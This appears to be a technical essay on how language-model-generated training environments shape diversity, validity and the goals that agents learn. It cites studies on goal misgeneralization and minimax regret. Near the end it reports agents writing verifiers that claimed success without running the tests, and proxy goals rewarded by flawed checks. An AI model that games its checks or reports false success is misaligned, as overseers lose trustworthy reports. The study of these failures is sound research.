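Applying temperature to the probability of a whole program requires a sum over all possible programs, which nobody can compute for real programs. In *Long Horizon Temperature Scaling*, Shih, Sadigh and Ermon (2023) call the ordinary token-by-token method myopic and fine-tune models to approximate the whole-sequence version, though they tested this on images and ordinary text. At temperatures above 1, whole-program tempering would also raise the probability of broken programs the most, because they vastly outnumber working ones.

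### Validity and diversity

Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, study this conflict between variety and working output. Let V be the set of valid outputs. They define

$$\mathrm{Val}(p)=\sum_{y\in V}p(y),\qquad \mathrm{Div}(p)=\frac{e^{H(\tilde p)}}{|V|},$$

where p̃ is the distribution restricted to valid outputs and H is its entropy. Validity is therefore the mass on valid outputs, and diversity is the effective number divided by the count of valid outputs. In the four-kind example from earlier, validity is 72.5%. Treating each kind as one output, diversity is 2.0 ÷ 4, or about 0.5.

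The definition of diversity assumes that all valid outputs are equally desirable. That is reasonable when the task is to name a random US state, but for programs it raises Laplace's problem again, because the same maze program with renamed variables would count as another valid output.

Banayeeanzade and colleagues identify two faults in models' token probabilities. A model has poor order calibration if it ranks some invalid tokens above valid ones. It has poor shape calibration if a token's probability is not proportional to the number of valid outputs that begin with that token. In the example above, a model with perfect shape calibration would start a card game 1,000 times out of 1,001.

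One experiment tested whether a model ranks good next tokens above bad ones. For each candidate token, the model had to continue an unfinished text with that token and then complete it with its most probable tokens, and a second model judged the result. In a story that began with "In", the candidate ranked 208th produced the misspelling "Ineeded", while the one ranked 35,007th, "Darth", led to a story that the judge gave full marks. Any cutoff by rank must therefore exclude some good continuations or admit some bad ones. The judge agreed with human raters about 81% of the time, so its individual judgments are noisy.

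The study then varied up to three tokens in a row. Even the best possible cutoffs excluded more valid continuations at each further step. Larger models did slightly better on average, but none avoided the problem. The study covers 14 models.

One test of the distribution's shape used prompts for random digits and random US states, where every valid answer could be listed and its exact probability computed. Raising the temperature made rare valid answers more likely, but it increased the probability of invalid answers even more. This trade-off between diversity and validity was worse for sequences of four digits than for sequences of two. An idealized cutoff, which keeps exactly as many tokens as there are valid ones, gave full validity and full diversity on the states with Llama-3.1-8B. In that case the model ranked the valid tokens above the invalid ones, and the standard cutoffs failed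 because they kept too many or too few tokens. When the digits also had to satisfy a limit on their sum, even the idealized cutoff did not achieve both full validity and full diversity.

### How small losses compound

Two theorems extend these results to longer outputs. The first is about cutoffs and assumes that the generator samples uniformly from the tokens it keeps. Suppose a program contains 100 choices, and at each one, any cutoff that keeps the local error rate below 1% also excludes 10% of the remaining valid programs. If 90% of the generated programs must be valid, at most 10 of the choices can have a looser cutoff. Because of the cutoffs at the other 90, the generator can produce at most 0.9⁹⁰ of the valid programs, which is less than 1 in 10,000.

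The second theorem concerns temperature, and applies even if every valid token ranks above every invalid one. It assumes that token probabilities fall by a constant factor from each rank to the next. If validity is at least 1 − ε and the program has m positions with two or more valid options, then

$$\mathrm{Div}(p)\le e^{-m\,c(\epsilon)},$$

where c(ε) is positive and approaches ln 2 as ε approaches zero. Under a very strict validity requirement, each extra choice therefore roughly halves the bound on diversity.

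A shrinking fraction of the valid programs can still be a large number. Under the theorem's assumptions, 100 equally sharp choices with two valid options each and 90% validity give an effective number of about 1.2 million, out of 10³⁰ valid programs. That is far more environments than most pipelines need. A more serious problem is that the less likely option appears only 3% of the time at each choice. If one choice is whether a maze's walls can move, and fixed walls are more likely, 97% of the mazes will have fixed walls.

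Programs also have an advantage over stories here, because a filter can run them and discard the failures. The developer can therefore accept less than 90% validity and raise the temperature. If she accepts 10% validity, the less likely option appears 13% of the time at each choice, and each working program takes 10 attempts on average. At 1% validity, it appears 17.5% of the time and each working program takes 100 attempts. Raising the temperature can thus add some variety, but the number of attempts soon becomes unreasonable.

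These figures come from a simplified model, and there is little evidence for long programs. The exact experiments stopped at four digits, and the only one on code used a single programming problem, where valid and invalid solutions were mixed throughout the ranking. Banayeeanzade and colleagues say that the theory explains how the conflict can arise and is not a literal description of language models. Real programs have stretches where almost every token is forced, and others where one early token determines the whole design. Nobody has measured how many of the choices in a generated environment behave like the theorem's m positions.

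### Seeds, personas and taxonomies

A prompt can change those early design choices directly. Seed lists, personas and taxonomies all work by replacing one prompt with many. If the pipeline draws a seed s with probability w(s) and adds it to the prompt, the distribution over environments becomes

$$q(e)=\sum_s w(s)\,q(e\mid s).$$

The developer sets w, and can read and change it. SPADE's outside documents worked as seeds in this sense. But the generator still determines q(e | s). If it puts the goal in the bottom right corner in 80% of its mazes whatever the theme, adding more themes won't change that percentage.

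Personas are seeds that describe an imagined author, such as a chess teacher or a bus driver. They may do little on their own to shift the distribution. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) cites a finding that detailed personas do not make a model's vocabulary more varied.

A taxonomy arranges seeds in a tree. If each draw chooses evenly at every split, the shape of the tree determines how often each seed is drawn. Suppose the first split is between board games and puzzles, with 2 kinds of board game and 20 kinds of puzzle below it. Choosing evenly at each split gives each kind of board game 25% of the draws and each kind of puzzle 2.5%. Choosing evenly among all 22 kinds gives each one about 4.5%. If a language model writes the taxonomy, it may also leave out the kinds that the generator already rarely produces.

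Telling the model what to avoid is less reliable. Mozo Quesada and colleagues tested this on character names in 44,782 stories by 20 models. Before any such instruction, two random characters from the same model shared a name 7.3% of the time. Telling the models to avoid clichéd names did not help. Banning each model's 20 favourite names cut matches on familiar favourites from 7.0% to 0.2%, but matches on other names rose to 1.4% as models repeated replacements such as "Hemlock". The share of English names that appear in official records fell from 52% to 20%, so the ban also pushed the models towards invented names.

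Keeping a running count of the names already used worked better. The model wrote each story with blanks for the names, then proposed five sets of names with a probability for each. The program rejected any set containing a name that 2% or more of the characters already had, and chose the most probable set that remained. This reduced collisions to 0.4% but used 3.3 times the original number of tokens. A pipeline could treat the goal's position in a maze the same way, but someone would first have to identify the position as a separate choice, whereas a name is easy to isolate.

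### Verbalized sampling

The step in which the model proposes several answers with probabilities comes from Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*. They trace some of models' repetitiveness to typicality bias, which is people's tendency to prefer familiar text even when it is no better. They write the reward that preference tuning learns as

$$r(x)=r_{\text{true}}(x)+\alpha\ln p_0(x),$$

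leaving out a noise term. Here p₀ is the model before tuning, and α measures the bias. Putting this reward into the earlier formula for preference tuning gives

$$p^{*}(x)\;\propto\;p_0(x)^{\gamma}\,e^{r_{\text{true}}(x)/\beta},\qquad \gamma=1+\frac{\alpha}{\beta}.$$

Among equally good responses, tuning therefore raises the original probabilities to the power γ. If two responses start at 60% and 40%, a γ of 2 makes them 69% and 31%, and a γ of 6 makes them 92% and 8%. This is the same as lowering the temperature on whole outputs. Ordinary sampling temperature applies to each token separately, so raising it afterwards will not exactly undo the change.

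Zhang and colleagues tested for the bias on 6,874 pairs of responses that human raters had scored as equally correct. On average, the raters found the more typical response more helpful, and the estimated α was 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which untuned model was used to measure typicality. These estimates support the direction of the effect but don't give a value of γ for any particular model, partly because the study measured probability per token while the formula uses the probability of the whole response.

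A prompt can make a model's responses more varied by asking for several at once, say five, with a probability for each. A model asked for one joke about coffee tends to give the most typical one, whereas the typical answer to a request for a distribution is a range of jokes. In creative writing, this method gave 1.6 to 2.1 times the diversity of asking directly and recovered about two thirds of the untuned model's diversity. When asked for US states in this way, Claude 4 Sonnet stated probabilities close to the states' frequencies in a large text corpus, whereas direct requests kept producing California and Texas.

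It is less clear how much asking for probabilities contributes. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared verbalized sampling with asking for all the answers at once. On a set of simple questions, with up to 100 answers allowed, GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the possible answers when asked for all of them, 87.2% when the prompt also asked for probabilities, and 77.6% with the original verbalized sampling prompt. Asking for probabilities raised Llama 8B's coverage by about one percentage point. These results suggest that much of the gain comes from asking for several answers together, though they may not apply to jokes, because the questions tested have definite lists of answers.

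A generator can't easily write five complete programs in one reply, and Zhang and colleagues found that quality fell when they asked for too many responses at once. It could instead propose five short descriptions and then write code for one, much as IFG does for simulated rooms, but this would vary only the choices that the descriptions mention. The method is also meant to recover the distribution the model had before tuning. That distribution reflects what people write about, which may be a poor mix for training an agent.

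### Fine-tuning towards a sample

Developers can fine-tune a model toward any distribution they have examples of. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) measures spread by the collision probability C, the chance that two independent outputs match. The ratio R is the model's C divided by the target's. If R is 2, the model has half as many effective choices as the target, and if R is below 1, the model is more varied than the target.

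They also prove a bound for a model q and a target p:

$$|C(p)-C(q)|\le\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}.$$

A model that matches the target closely enough must therefore have about the right spread, but the bound is loose when the target is varied. If the target has 100 equally likely kinds and the divergence is 0.01, C could still be as high as 0.11, which corresponds to 9 equally likely kinds.

In practice, fine-tuning did much better than the bound guarantees. The researchers trained four small models, with 2 to 4 billion parameters, on people's answers to three large opinion surveys. Three of the models started with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. With more than about 3,000 training examples, all four models had ratios within 10% of 1 on every survey. Training on small datasets could move the ratio further from 1. The model that started closest to the right spread reached a ratio of 2.2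 on one survey before falling back towards 1.

A repeat of the experiment used Python solutions to programming problems and compared programs by the structure of their code. Two models began with too little variety and two with too much, with median ratios from 0.74 to 1.64. Training on human solutions moved all four ratios towards 1. But some of the excess variety may have come from mistakes, because the human programs were all accepted solutions, while the generated ones only had to parse, and incorrect programs can vary in more ways than correct ones.

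A ratio of 1 also does not show which outputs are common. A generator that writes 60% card games and 10% mazes has the same collision probability as one with those shares swapped. The survey experiments separately checked how well the distributions matched, but a developer who looked only at R could miss such a swap.

The main obstacle to fine-tuning a generator of training environments is that nobody has thousands of samples from an ideal distribution over environments. Surveys can use people's responses as the target sample, and programming problems can use submitted solutions. Fine-tuning on existing hand-written suites would teach the generator the habits of the people who wrote them, such as favoring counting problems, as in RLVE.

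*CreativityNeuro* (Schapiro, Park and colleagues, 2026) adjusts a model's weights without needing a sample. It finds the weights that matter more for prompts such as "Surprise me" than for prompts such as "Be precise", and multiplies them by a constant greater than 1. In tests with six models, people rated the resulting ideas as more original but less useful. The method moves a generator away from its usual outputs but doesn't set the direction, so it cannot produce a chosen mix of environments.

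### Forcing valid syntax

All these controls leave some programs broken. Constrained decoding prevents one kind of failure, which is text that violates a given grammar. At each step, it blocks every token that could not lead to a valid text and rescales the remaining probabilities. The resulting distribution can be very different from the one produced by generating freely and discarding invalid programs.

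*The Parser Already Knows* (2026) illustrates this with strings of five binary digits. A model gives all of them the same probability, but the grammar allows only 00000 and the 16 strings that start with 1. Discarding invalid strings leaves each of the 17 valid ones with a probability of 1/17. Under constrained decoding, the first digit is still 0 half the time, and the grammar then forces four more zeros. So 00000 has a probability of 1/2, and each of the others has a probability of 1/32.

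*Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) gives the exact correction. Let s(h) be the chance that text h, continued freely, ends up valid. The distribution that results from discarding failures is

$$p(v\mid h,\text{valid})=p(v\mid h)\,\frac{s(hv)}{s(h)}.$$

Constrained decoding checks only whether s(hv) is above zero, so in the example it treats an initial 0, where s is 1/16, the same as an initial 1, where s is 1. Computing s exactly requires adding up the probabilities of all valid endings, which is generally impractical, according to *GrammarRL* (2026). In *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) developed an approximate correction called ASAp. In their tests, which included code generation, ASAp's outputs often had a higher probability under the original model than those of ordinary constrained decoding.

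For training environments, the uncorrected version might sometimes be preferable. Suppose the generator's first token settles the kind of environment, and a perfect mask could prevent every later failure. The four kinds would then keep their original shares, including mazes with moving walls, which would otherwise become rarer because they are hard to write. But the mask would have to force some of those mazes into endings to which the generator assigns very low probability, and they might be poor environments. A real grammar is also much weaker than a perfect mask. It can guarantee matching brackets, but not that a maze has a route to the goal, because that depends on what happens when the program runs.

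### Several generators

Mixing the output of several models adds variety only to the extent that they write different environments. Suppose half of each model's draws are a single environment that all the models write, and the other half are split evenly among five that no other model writes. One model then has an effective number of environments of 4.5, two models together have 6.3, and ten have 14. Ten models with no environments in common would have 45. In general, mixing k models multiplies the effective number by k to the power 1 − s, where s is the share of draws they have in common.

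The shared favourite still makes up half the draws no matter how many models are in the mixture, just as "light" would stay common in poems from any mix of models. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* trains a router to choose a model for each request. This could use the differences between models more efficiently than an even mixture, but it can't produce an environment that none of the models writes.

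### Rejection sampling towards a stated target

If the developer can say exactly what mix she wants, she can get it by discarding draws. Let q be the current distribution and τ the target, and let M be the largest value of τ(e) ÷ q(e) over all environments. Rejection sampling keeps each draw with probability

$$a(e)=\frac{\tau(e)}{M\,q(e)}.$$

Environment e then appears among the kept draws in proportion to q(e) × a(e), which is τ(e) ÷ M, so the kept draws follow the target exactly. Each kept draw takes M attempts on average.

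Suppose the generator writes more working mazes with fixed walls than with moving walls, and the target is an even split. The procedure keeps every working maze with moving walls and an equal number with fixed walls.

| Current share with moving walls | Fixed-wall mazes to keep | Draws per maze kept |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1 in 3 | 2 |
| 5% | 1 in 19 | 10 |
| 1% | 1 in 99 | 50 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 999 | 500 |

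The number of attempts needed when rejecting unprompted draws grows in proportion to the mismatch, and no number is enough if the generator never writes the rarer kind. Asking for a kind by name takes far fewer attempts when the generator complies. In the four-kind example, getting equal numbers took about 4 attempts per environment if the developer could request each kind. Rejecting unprompted draws would take 50, because only 0.5% of attempts produce a working maze with moving walls.

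The developer must also know both probabilities. If she believes that 5% of the mazes have moving walls and the true figure is 1%, she will keep 1 in 19 of the other mazes and end up with 16% moving walls instead of the intended 50%. With only two kinds of maze, she can avoid this error by setting a quota for each. She then needs a way to tell them apart but no estimate of q. Quotas don't help when the target is a distribution over individual environments. In that case she needs q(e), which nobody can generally compute.

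Discarding programs to correct the share of each kind doesn't change the mix within a kind. If 80% of the mazes with moving walls have the goal in the corner, 80% of those kept will too. The developer can add the goal's position to the target, but each added feature multiplies the number of programs that must be generated. If each feature has two options, chosen independently, and the generator produces one option 80% of the time when the target is an even split, correcting one feature takes 2.5 draws per program kept. Correcting five takes 98, and correcting twenty takes about 91 million. For more than a handful of features, making them parameters of the program and setting their frequencies directly takes far less computation.

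## What the distribution does to the goals a policy learns

A developer can correct only the features of the distribution that she has thought of. Other features will have the same value in nearly every environment, and if one of them always accompanies success, the policy may learn to pursue it instead of what the developer intended. In this failure, called goal misgeneralization, the policy remains competent in new situations but pursues a proxy goal that matched the intended goal in the behaviour it required during most of training.

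*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) illustrates goal misgeneralization with a mouse that has to find cheese in a maze. In most training mazes the cheese is in the top left corner, so a mouse that learns to go to the corner does as well as one that learns to go to the cheese. When the cheese is somewhere else, the first mouse still navigates around the walls to the corner and stays there, and more training in navigation would only help it reach the corner faster.

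### Distinguishing levels

Whether training can correct the mouse depends on how often it encounters a maze in which the two goals conflict. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended one, so training on that level does not push the agent away from the proxy goal. A level is C-distinguishing if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy goal earns a return more than C below the best possible under the intended goal.

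A maze with the cheese in the corner is non-distinguishing. This holds even if walls seal off the corner, because every policy then earns zero under both goals. Most mazes with the cheese elsewhere are distinguishing, including those where walls seal off the corner but not the cheese. The mouse can't reach the corner in those mazes, so every policy is optimal for the proxy goal, even one that ignores the cheese.

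Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training and β their share in deployment. The dangerous case is when α is near 0 and β is near 1.

### Why a near-optimal policy can have the wrong goal

Training rarely finds the best possible policy. Suppose that returns lie between 0 and 1, and that training stops at a policy whose expected return is within ε of the best. The value of ε depends on where training happens to end, and nobody sets it directly.

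Theorem 1 of Abdel Sadek and colleagues states that if α ≤ ε, at least one policy within that distance is optimal for the proxy goal in deployment and falls more than βC short of the best return under the intended goal. The proof constructs a policy that pursues the proxy goal everywhere. This costs nothing in non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in each distinguishing level, so

$$V_{\text{train}}(\pi^{*})-V_{\text{train}}(\pi_{\text{proxy}})\;\le\;\alpha\cdot 1\;\le\;\varepsilon .$$

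For example, suppose the best return in every maze is 0.9 and the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of training mazes. A mouse that always goes to the corner, and never runs into the cheese on the way, averages 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.891. That is 0.009 below the best, so with an ε of 0.01 training could end with this mouse. If the cheese is never in the corner in deployment, the mouse's return is 0 instead of 0.9.

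The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because the proxy goal's actual loss is α times its average loss in a distinguishing level. Here that average is 0.9, so the mouse stays within ε until α exceeds about 1.1%.

The theorem shows that goal misgeneralization is possible, not that it is likely. A mouse that always goes to the cheese is also within ε of the best, and so is one that stands still whenever the cheese is away from the corner, though nobody would expect training to produce that one. Which policy training finds depends on inductive bias, the tendency of a network and its training algorithm to reach some solutions rather than others. Abdel Sadek and colleagues leave inductive bias out of the theorem, so it gives no probability for any of these policies.

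### Why minimax regret excludes it

Theorem 2 concerns a different objective, minimizing the policy's worst-case regret over all levels in Θ. By the theorem, a policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the smallest achievable has a return within ε of the best under every deployment distribution over Θ, whatever α and β are.

The proof assumes that the policy can see the whole level. Such a policy could act optimally in every level, so the smallest achievable worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε in every level, and so at most ε on average under any distribution. The mouse that goes to the corner has a regret of 0.9 in every maze with the cheese elsewhere, so minimax regret excludes that policy even if such mazes make up only one millionth of training.

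Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse, that a policy within ε of the best under every possible distribution must be within ε of minimax regret. An imperfect adversary weakens the guarantee only gradually. If its levels are within δ of the worst case for the policy, and the policy is within ε of the best response to them, the policy's return in deployment is within ε + δ of the best.

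Maximizing the worst-case return instead would not work. Every policy gets a return of zero in a maze where the cheese is sealed off, so if Θ contains such a maze, all policies have the same worst case.

### What happened in three grid worlds

Abdel Sadek and colleagues then ran training experiments in three grid worlds. For each world, they wrote one program that generates mostly non-distinguishing levels and another that generates mostly distinguishing ones. They mixed the two with α between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10, and also ran training with α at 0 and at 1. They tested each policy on 256 distinguishing levels. The last column gives the rough share of distinguishing levels at which domain randomization over the fixed mixture began to produce the intended goal.

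| Environment | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish, which usually holds the cheese | 1% |
| Keys and chests | Open chests with keys | Collect keys | 10% |

In the keys-and-chests environment, most training levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, so every key is worth collecting. The test levels have 10 keys and 3 chests, and an agent that has learned to collect keys as a goal in itself wastes time on the extra ones.

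Below these shares, the policies still did well in ordinary levels, and in distinguishing levels they scored highly on the proxy goal. So they had learned to navigate, but toward the wrong goal. These results provide evidence about likelihood, which Theorem 1 does not, although they come from small networks in simple worlds. The required share also varies by environment. Langosco and colleagues (2022), whose experiments inspired these, found that 2% was enough in a modified version of the video game CoinRun.

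The regret-based methods needed far fewer distinguishing levels. One of them, robust prioritized level replay, works with a buffer of stored levels:

1. It draws new levels from the training mixture and estimates the policy's regret in each.
2. It keeps the levels with the highest estimates in the buffer.
3. It trains the policy only on levels from the buffer, and updates their estimates as the policy changes.

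A mouse that ignores the cheese has high regret in the rare mazes where the cheese isn't in its usual place, so those mazes accumulate in the buffer. A second method, ACCEL, also makes small random edits to the mazes it trains on, so it can produce more mazes like a rare one it has found.

In the corner maze, every regret-based method led to the intended goal at an α of 1%, while domain randomization needed 10%. The most effective combination was ACCEL with an oracle, a graph algorithm that computes the best possible return in each level. It was robust in all three worlds at every positive α tested, down to 0.001%.

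Most environments have no such oracle. The more realistic estimator uses the best return the agent has ever achieved in a level. With that estimator, ACCEL did worse than domain randomization in the keys and chests world. Chests are scarce in its distinguishing levels, so the agent rarely earns a high return there by chance. The best recorded return therefore stays low, which keeps the estimated regret low too.

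### How a filter can lower α

When a language model writes the environments, α is the share of accepted programs in which a given proxy goal conflicts with the intended one. The executability filter can reduce that share, just as it made mazes with moving walls rarer.

Suppose that 2% of a generator's proposals are distinguishing, and that 30% of these pass the filter, compared with 90% of the rest. These figures are invented, but such a gap could arise in at least two ways. The generator may make more mistakes when it departs from its usual design. Or the filter may assume that design, for example by testing whether a maze is solvable with a program that searches only near the corner. After filtering, the share is

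$$\alpha=\frac{0.02\times 0.3}{0.02\times 0.3+0.98\times 0.9}=\frac{0.006}{0.888}\approx 0.7\%.$$

If ε is 1%, the condition of Theorem 1 fails before filtering, because 2% is greater than 1%, but holds afterwards. The filter causes this without any change to the generator, the agent or the training algorithm. With these values of α and ε, any filter that passes distinguishing programs at less than about half the rate of the others would have the same effect.

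Meeting the condition does not necessarily change the agent's goal. If the grid worlds are a guide, an agent in the corner maze would learn the proxy goal at both 0.7% and 2%. The filter could change which goal the agent learns in a case like the cheese on the dish, where the threshold was around 1%.

A small pool may also contain no distinguishing programs, which leaves selection with none to amplify, however well it estimates regret. Among 100 accepted programs, the chance of this is 51% after this filter, compared with 13% if the share of distinguishing programs had stayed at 2%.

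Difficulty checks can remove more of the mazes where the cheese is not in the corner. Once a mouse has learned to go to the corner, it fails nearly every attempt at these mazes. Regret is then high, but learnability, p(1 − p), where p is the success rate, is close to zero. EvoEnv's pipeline would reject an environment made of such mazes if the model failed all eight of its attempts. GRPO has a related weakness, because the mouse learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail. If it finds the cheese by chance in 1% of its attempts, every attempt fails in 92% of groups of 8 and 28% of groups of 128.

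Selection by success rate may therefore give much less protection than selection by regret once an agent has settled on the proxy goal. Selection by success rate might still help early in training, because a mouse that wanders at random finds the cheese in many different places. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that researchers have not studied learnability-based selection in connection with goal misgeneralization.

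### One directory in every sandbox

*K2-Horizon* (2026) shows how a feature that nobody thought to vary can affect a large language model. The paper describes six open models built by the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. To teach them programming, the team turned GitHub pull requests into coding tasks and recorded another model working on them, producing 2.3 million trajectories, or records of an agent's actions and what it saw.

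The team put a lot of effort into varying the tasks. Some were a single sentence and others came with step-by-step plans. They also differed in style, in how much of the code the agent was allowed to change, and in who appeared to be asking. But in every trajectory the code was in the same directory, /workspace.

The trained model kept looking for /workspace in evaluations where the code was somewhere else. On tasks that did not state the working directory, it used twice as many commands and its pass rate fell by 40%. The team does not say whether this means 40 percentage points or 40% of the original rate. From the fourth stage of mid-training onwards, the team used a version of the data that varied the directories and added a step where the agent checks its location. They give no figure for how well this worked.

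The case is only partly analogous to the mouse. The sandbox, rather than a language model writing environments, fixed the directory, and the trained model learned by imitating trajectories, not by reinforcement. It also learned a habit instead of a goal. As far as the evidence shows, it was still trying to complete the coding task but became worse at it, whereas a model with a misgeneralized goal would have competently done something else.

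The features the team had considered were varied, but this did not protect against an overlooked feature staying constant, and that lesson carries over. A diversity score based on task descriptions would have missed the problem, because the descriptions were diverse.

### When one model writes the world, the reward and the check

A generator that writes whole programs could produce many such constants, and its success checks could hide them. Suppose the model tends to put the cheese in the corner. It also writes the reward function and the code that decides whether the mouse has succeeded. Because it has put the cheese in the corner, it may check whether the mouse is at tile (1, 1) instead of whether the mouse has reached the cheese. Both checks give the same result in that program, so every test passes.

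The mistake shows only when something moves the cheese, such as a different random seed or a later edit. The level should then distinguish a mouse that seeks the cheese from one that seeks the corner, but it rewards the mouse for going to the corner. If different people had written the maze and the check, they would be less likely to share the assumption, and a mismatch between their code might have exposed it. A single author can build the same assumption into both the maze and the check in every environment.

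Wrongly rewarded levels do more harm than missing ones. Let r be the share of distinguishing levels in which the check rewards the proxy goal, and suppose that each level pays 1 for the rewarded goal and 0 for the other. In training, the intended goal then beats the proxy goal by

$$\alpha(1-r)-\alpha r=\alpha(1-2r).$$

When α is 0.7% and r is 30%, the advantage is 0.28% of the maximum return. If r is above one half, the proxy goal earns more, and better optimization makes the outcome worse.

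Existing systems show parts of this pattern. In OMNI-EPIC's wall-climbing task, the success function accepts any contact with the wall, so a robot can pass without climbing. *K2-Horizon* had one agent build both the environment and the verifier for its reinforcement learning tasks. In early runs, the agent often wrote verifiers that reported success without running the tests, so *K2-Horizon* added automatic checks and a second agent to audit the verifiers.

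The clearest example comes from the same team's science tasks. Sometimes the reference solution and the verifier contained the same wrong formula, so the solution passed while agents with the right answer failed. The team calls these concordant bugs and found that they were the leading cause of tasks that looked too hard because all four attempts failed. The team now requires that the solution and the verifier share no derivation code. An independent check also substitutes the expected answer back into the original problem, and a second model reviews each finished task without access to the first model's work.

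Using more copies of the same model to write tasks does not necessarily make the tasks more varied. When several agents looked for tasks in the same source, they settled on the same few types of problem. In materials science, most of their tasks drifted towards elastic tensors and Debye temperatures until the team gave each agent its own subfield.

These cases show that a single author can repeat an error across the parts of a task, and that several copies of a model can share a preference. They involve wrong formulas, weak tests and narrow topics, and none shows an agent acquiring a proxy goal as a result.

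### Reasons for doubt

Direct evidence for the whole argument is therefore scarce. In the grid-world experiments, researchers built the coincidence into the levels on purpose, and in the coding case it came from the sandbox. A direct test would be to train an agent on environments that a language model wrote freely, find a coincidence in them, and see what the agent pursues once that coincidence is gone.

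Varied prompts might also break many coincidences with little effort. If a prompt asks for a random cheese position in 10% of mazes and the generator complies, α rises to almost 10%, which is about the level that domain randomization needed in the corner maze. Elsewhere in its training, *K2-Horizon* randomized the names of tools and their parameters, the wording of prompts and, in one pipeline for office tasks, the path of the workspace. In another pipeline, an agent proposes ways to vary a task and an outside sampler picks among them, so the model determines which variations can occur but not how often each one does.

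This is probably the best practical defence, though the team did not measure how much it helped. It depends on a person or model listing the right feature to vary. The coding tasks also had varied prompts, but the directory was not among the features listed.

A further objection is that a language model, unlike the mouse, already has goals or knowledge when training starts. Its pretraining text covers cheese and mazes, and it can interpret an instruction that states the goal. Pretraining may make "go to the cheese" far more natural to learn than "go to the corner". Theorem 1 cannot settle this because it does not account for inductive bias. Starace (2023) has investigated using task descriptions in ordinary language to influence that bias.

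The directory case offers some support for this objection, since the reported damage was on tasks that did not state the directory. A sentence in the prompt may have been enough to override the habit. But the model acquired the habit despite pretraining on trillions of tokens, so pretraining does not prevent an agent from relying on a detail that stays constant in its later training data.

Pretraining could also make things worse when the agent and the generator share weights, as they do in SPADE and EvoEnv. If pretraining biases the model toward goals in corners, it may place goals there when it writes environments and go there when it acts in them. The agent would then start training with the proxy goal, and its environments would do little to correct it.

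### What the regret remedy requires

Regret-based selection can correct a proxy goal only if it can reach distinguishing levels. Prioritized level replay stores levels that the generator has already produced, so it cannot correct the goal when α is zero. In the main experiments, ACCEL's edits never turned a non-distinguishing level into a distinguishing one. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues allowed edits that could make this change, ACCEL prevented goal misgeneralization even when α was zero.

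Moving a piece of cheese is a simple edit that a person thought to include. A language model that rewrites programs can in principle make any edit, but whatever led it to put the cheese in the corner may also lead it to leave the cheese there. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that a developer who cannot reach any distinguishing levels before deployment may need a different approach. They cite Trinh and colleagues (2024), who have an agent detect unfamiliar situations and ask an expert for help.

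Selection also has to assign these levels high regret once it reaches them. SPADE estimates regret from how much a hint helps the agent, and the generator writes the hint. If the cheese is not in the corner of the maze but the hint still directs the agent there, the agent fails with or without the hint. The estimated regret is then zero, although the true regret is close to its maximum.

The guarantee is weaker still when the agent cannot see the whole level, which is normal for a generated program whose code is hidden. Theorem 2 does not cover this case, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove Theorem 3, which adds a gap to ε. The gap is the smallest achievable worst-case regret minus the smallest regret any policy could achieve in deployment. The earlier pair of programs that look identical but reward different doors can raise the smallest achievable worst-case regret to 0.5. In that case,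 if a policy could reach zero regret in deployment, Theorem 3 guarantees only a return within ε + 0.5 of the best.

That still excludes the mouse that always goes to the corner, whose regret is 0.9, but it no longer excludes a mouse that tosses a coin at the start of each maze and goes to the corner half the time, whose regret is about 0.45. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that a refinement of minimax regret like Beukman and colleagues' could address this.

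Finally, the reward must be right in the distinguishing levels, because the method that amplifies rare, informative levels also amplifies rare bugs. If the check at tile (1, 1) is wrong in some mazes, a mouse that goes to the cheese has high measured regret in those mazes. An adversary that selects mazes for high regret will find them and train the mouse to go to the corner.

Such bugs occur even in tasks that researchers use to compare leading models. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) reports on a revision of Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks for agents that work through a command line. In one task, a broken build had left the verifier without the correct answer to compare against, so it accepted outputs that the repaired version rejects. Across the agents tested, the pass rate on that task fell from 53.3% to 36.7% after the revision. An error like this in a training task would reward the agent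 for the wrong behaviour.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that reward functions are often wrong in unusual situations. They propose that future methods treat the intended goal as uncertain in rare distinguishing levels and reward the agent for behaving safely under that uncertainty.
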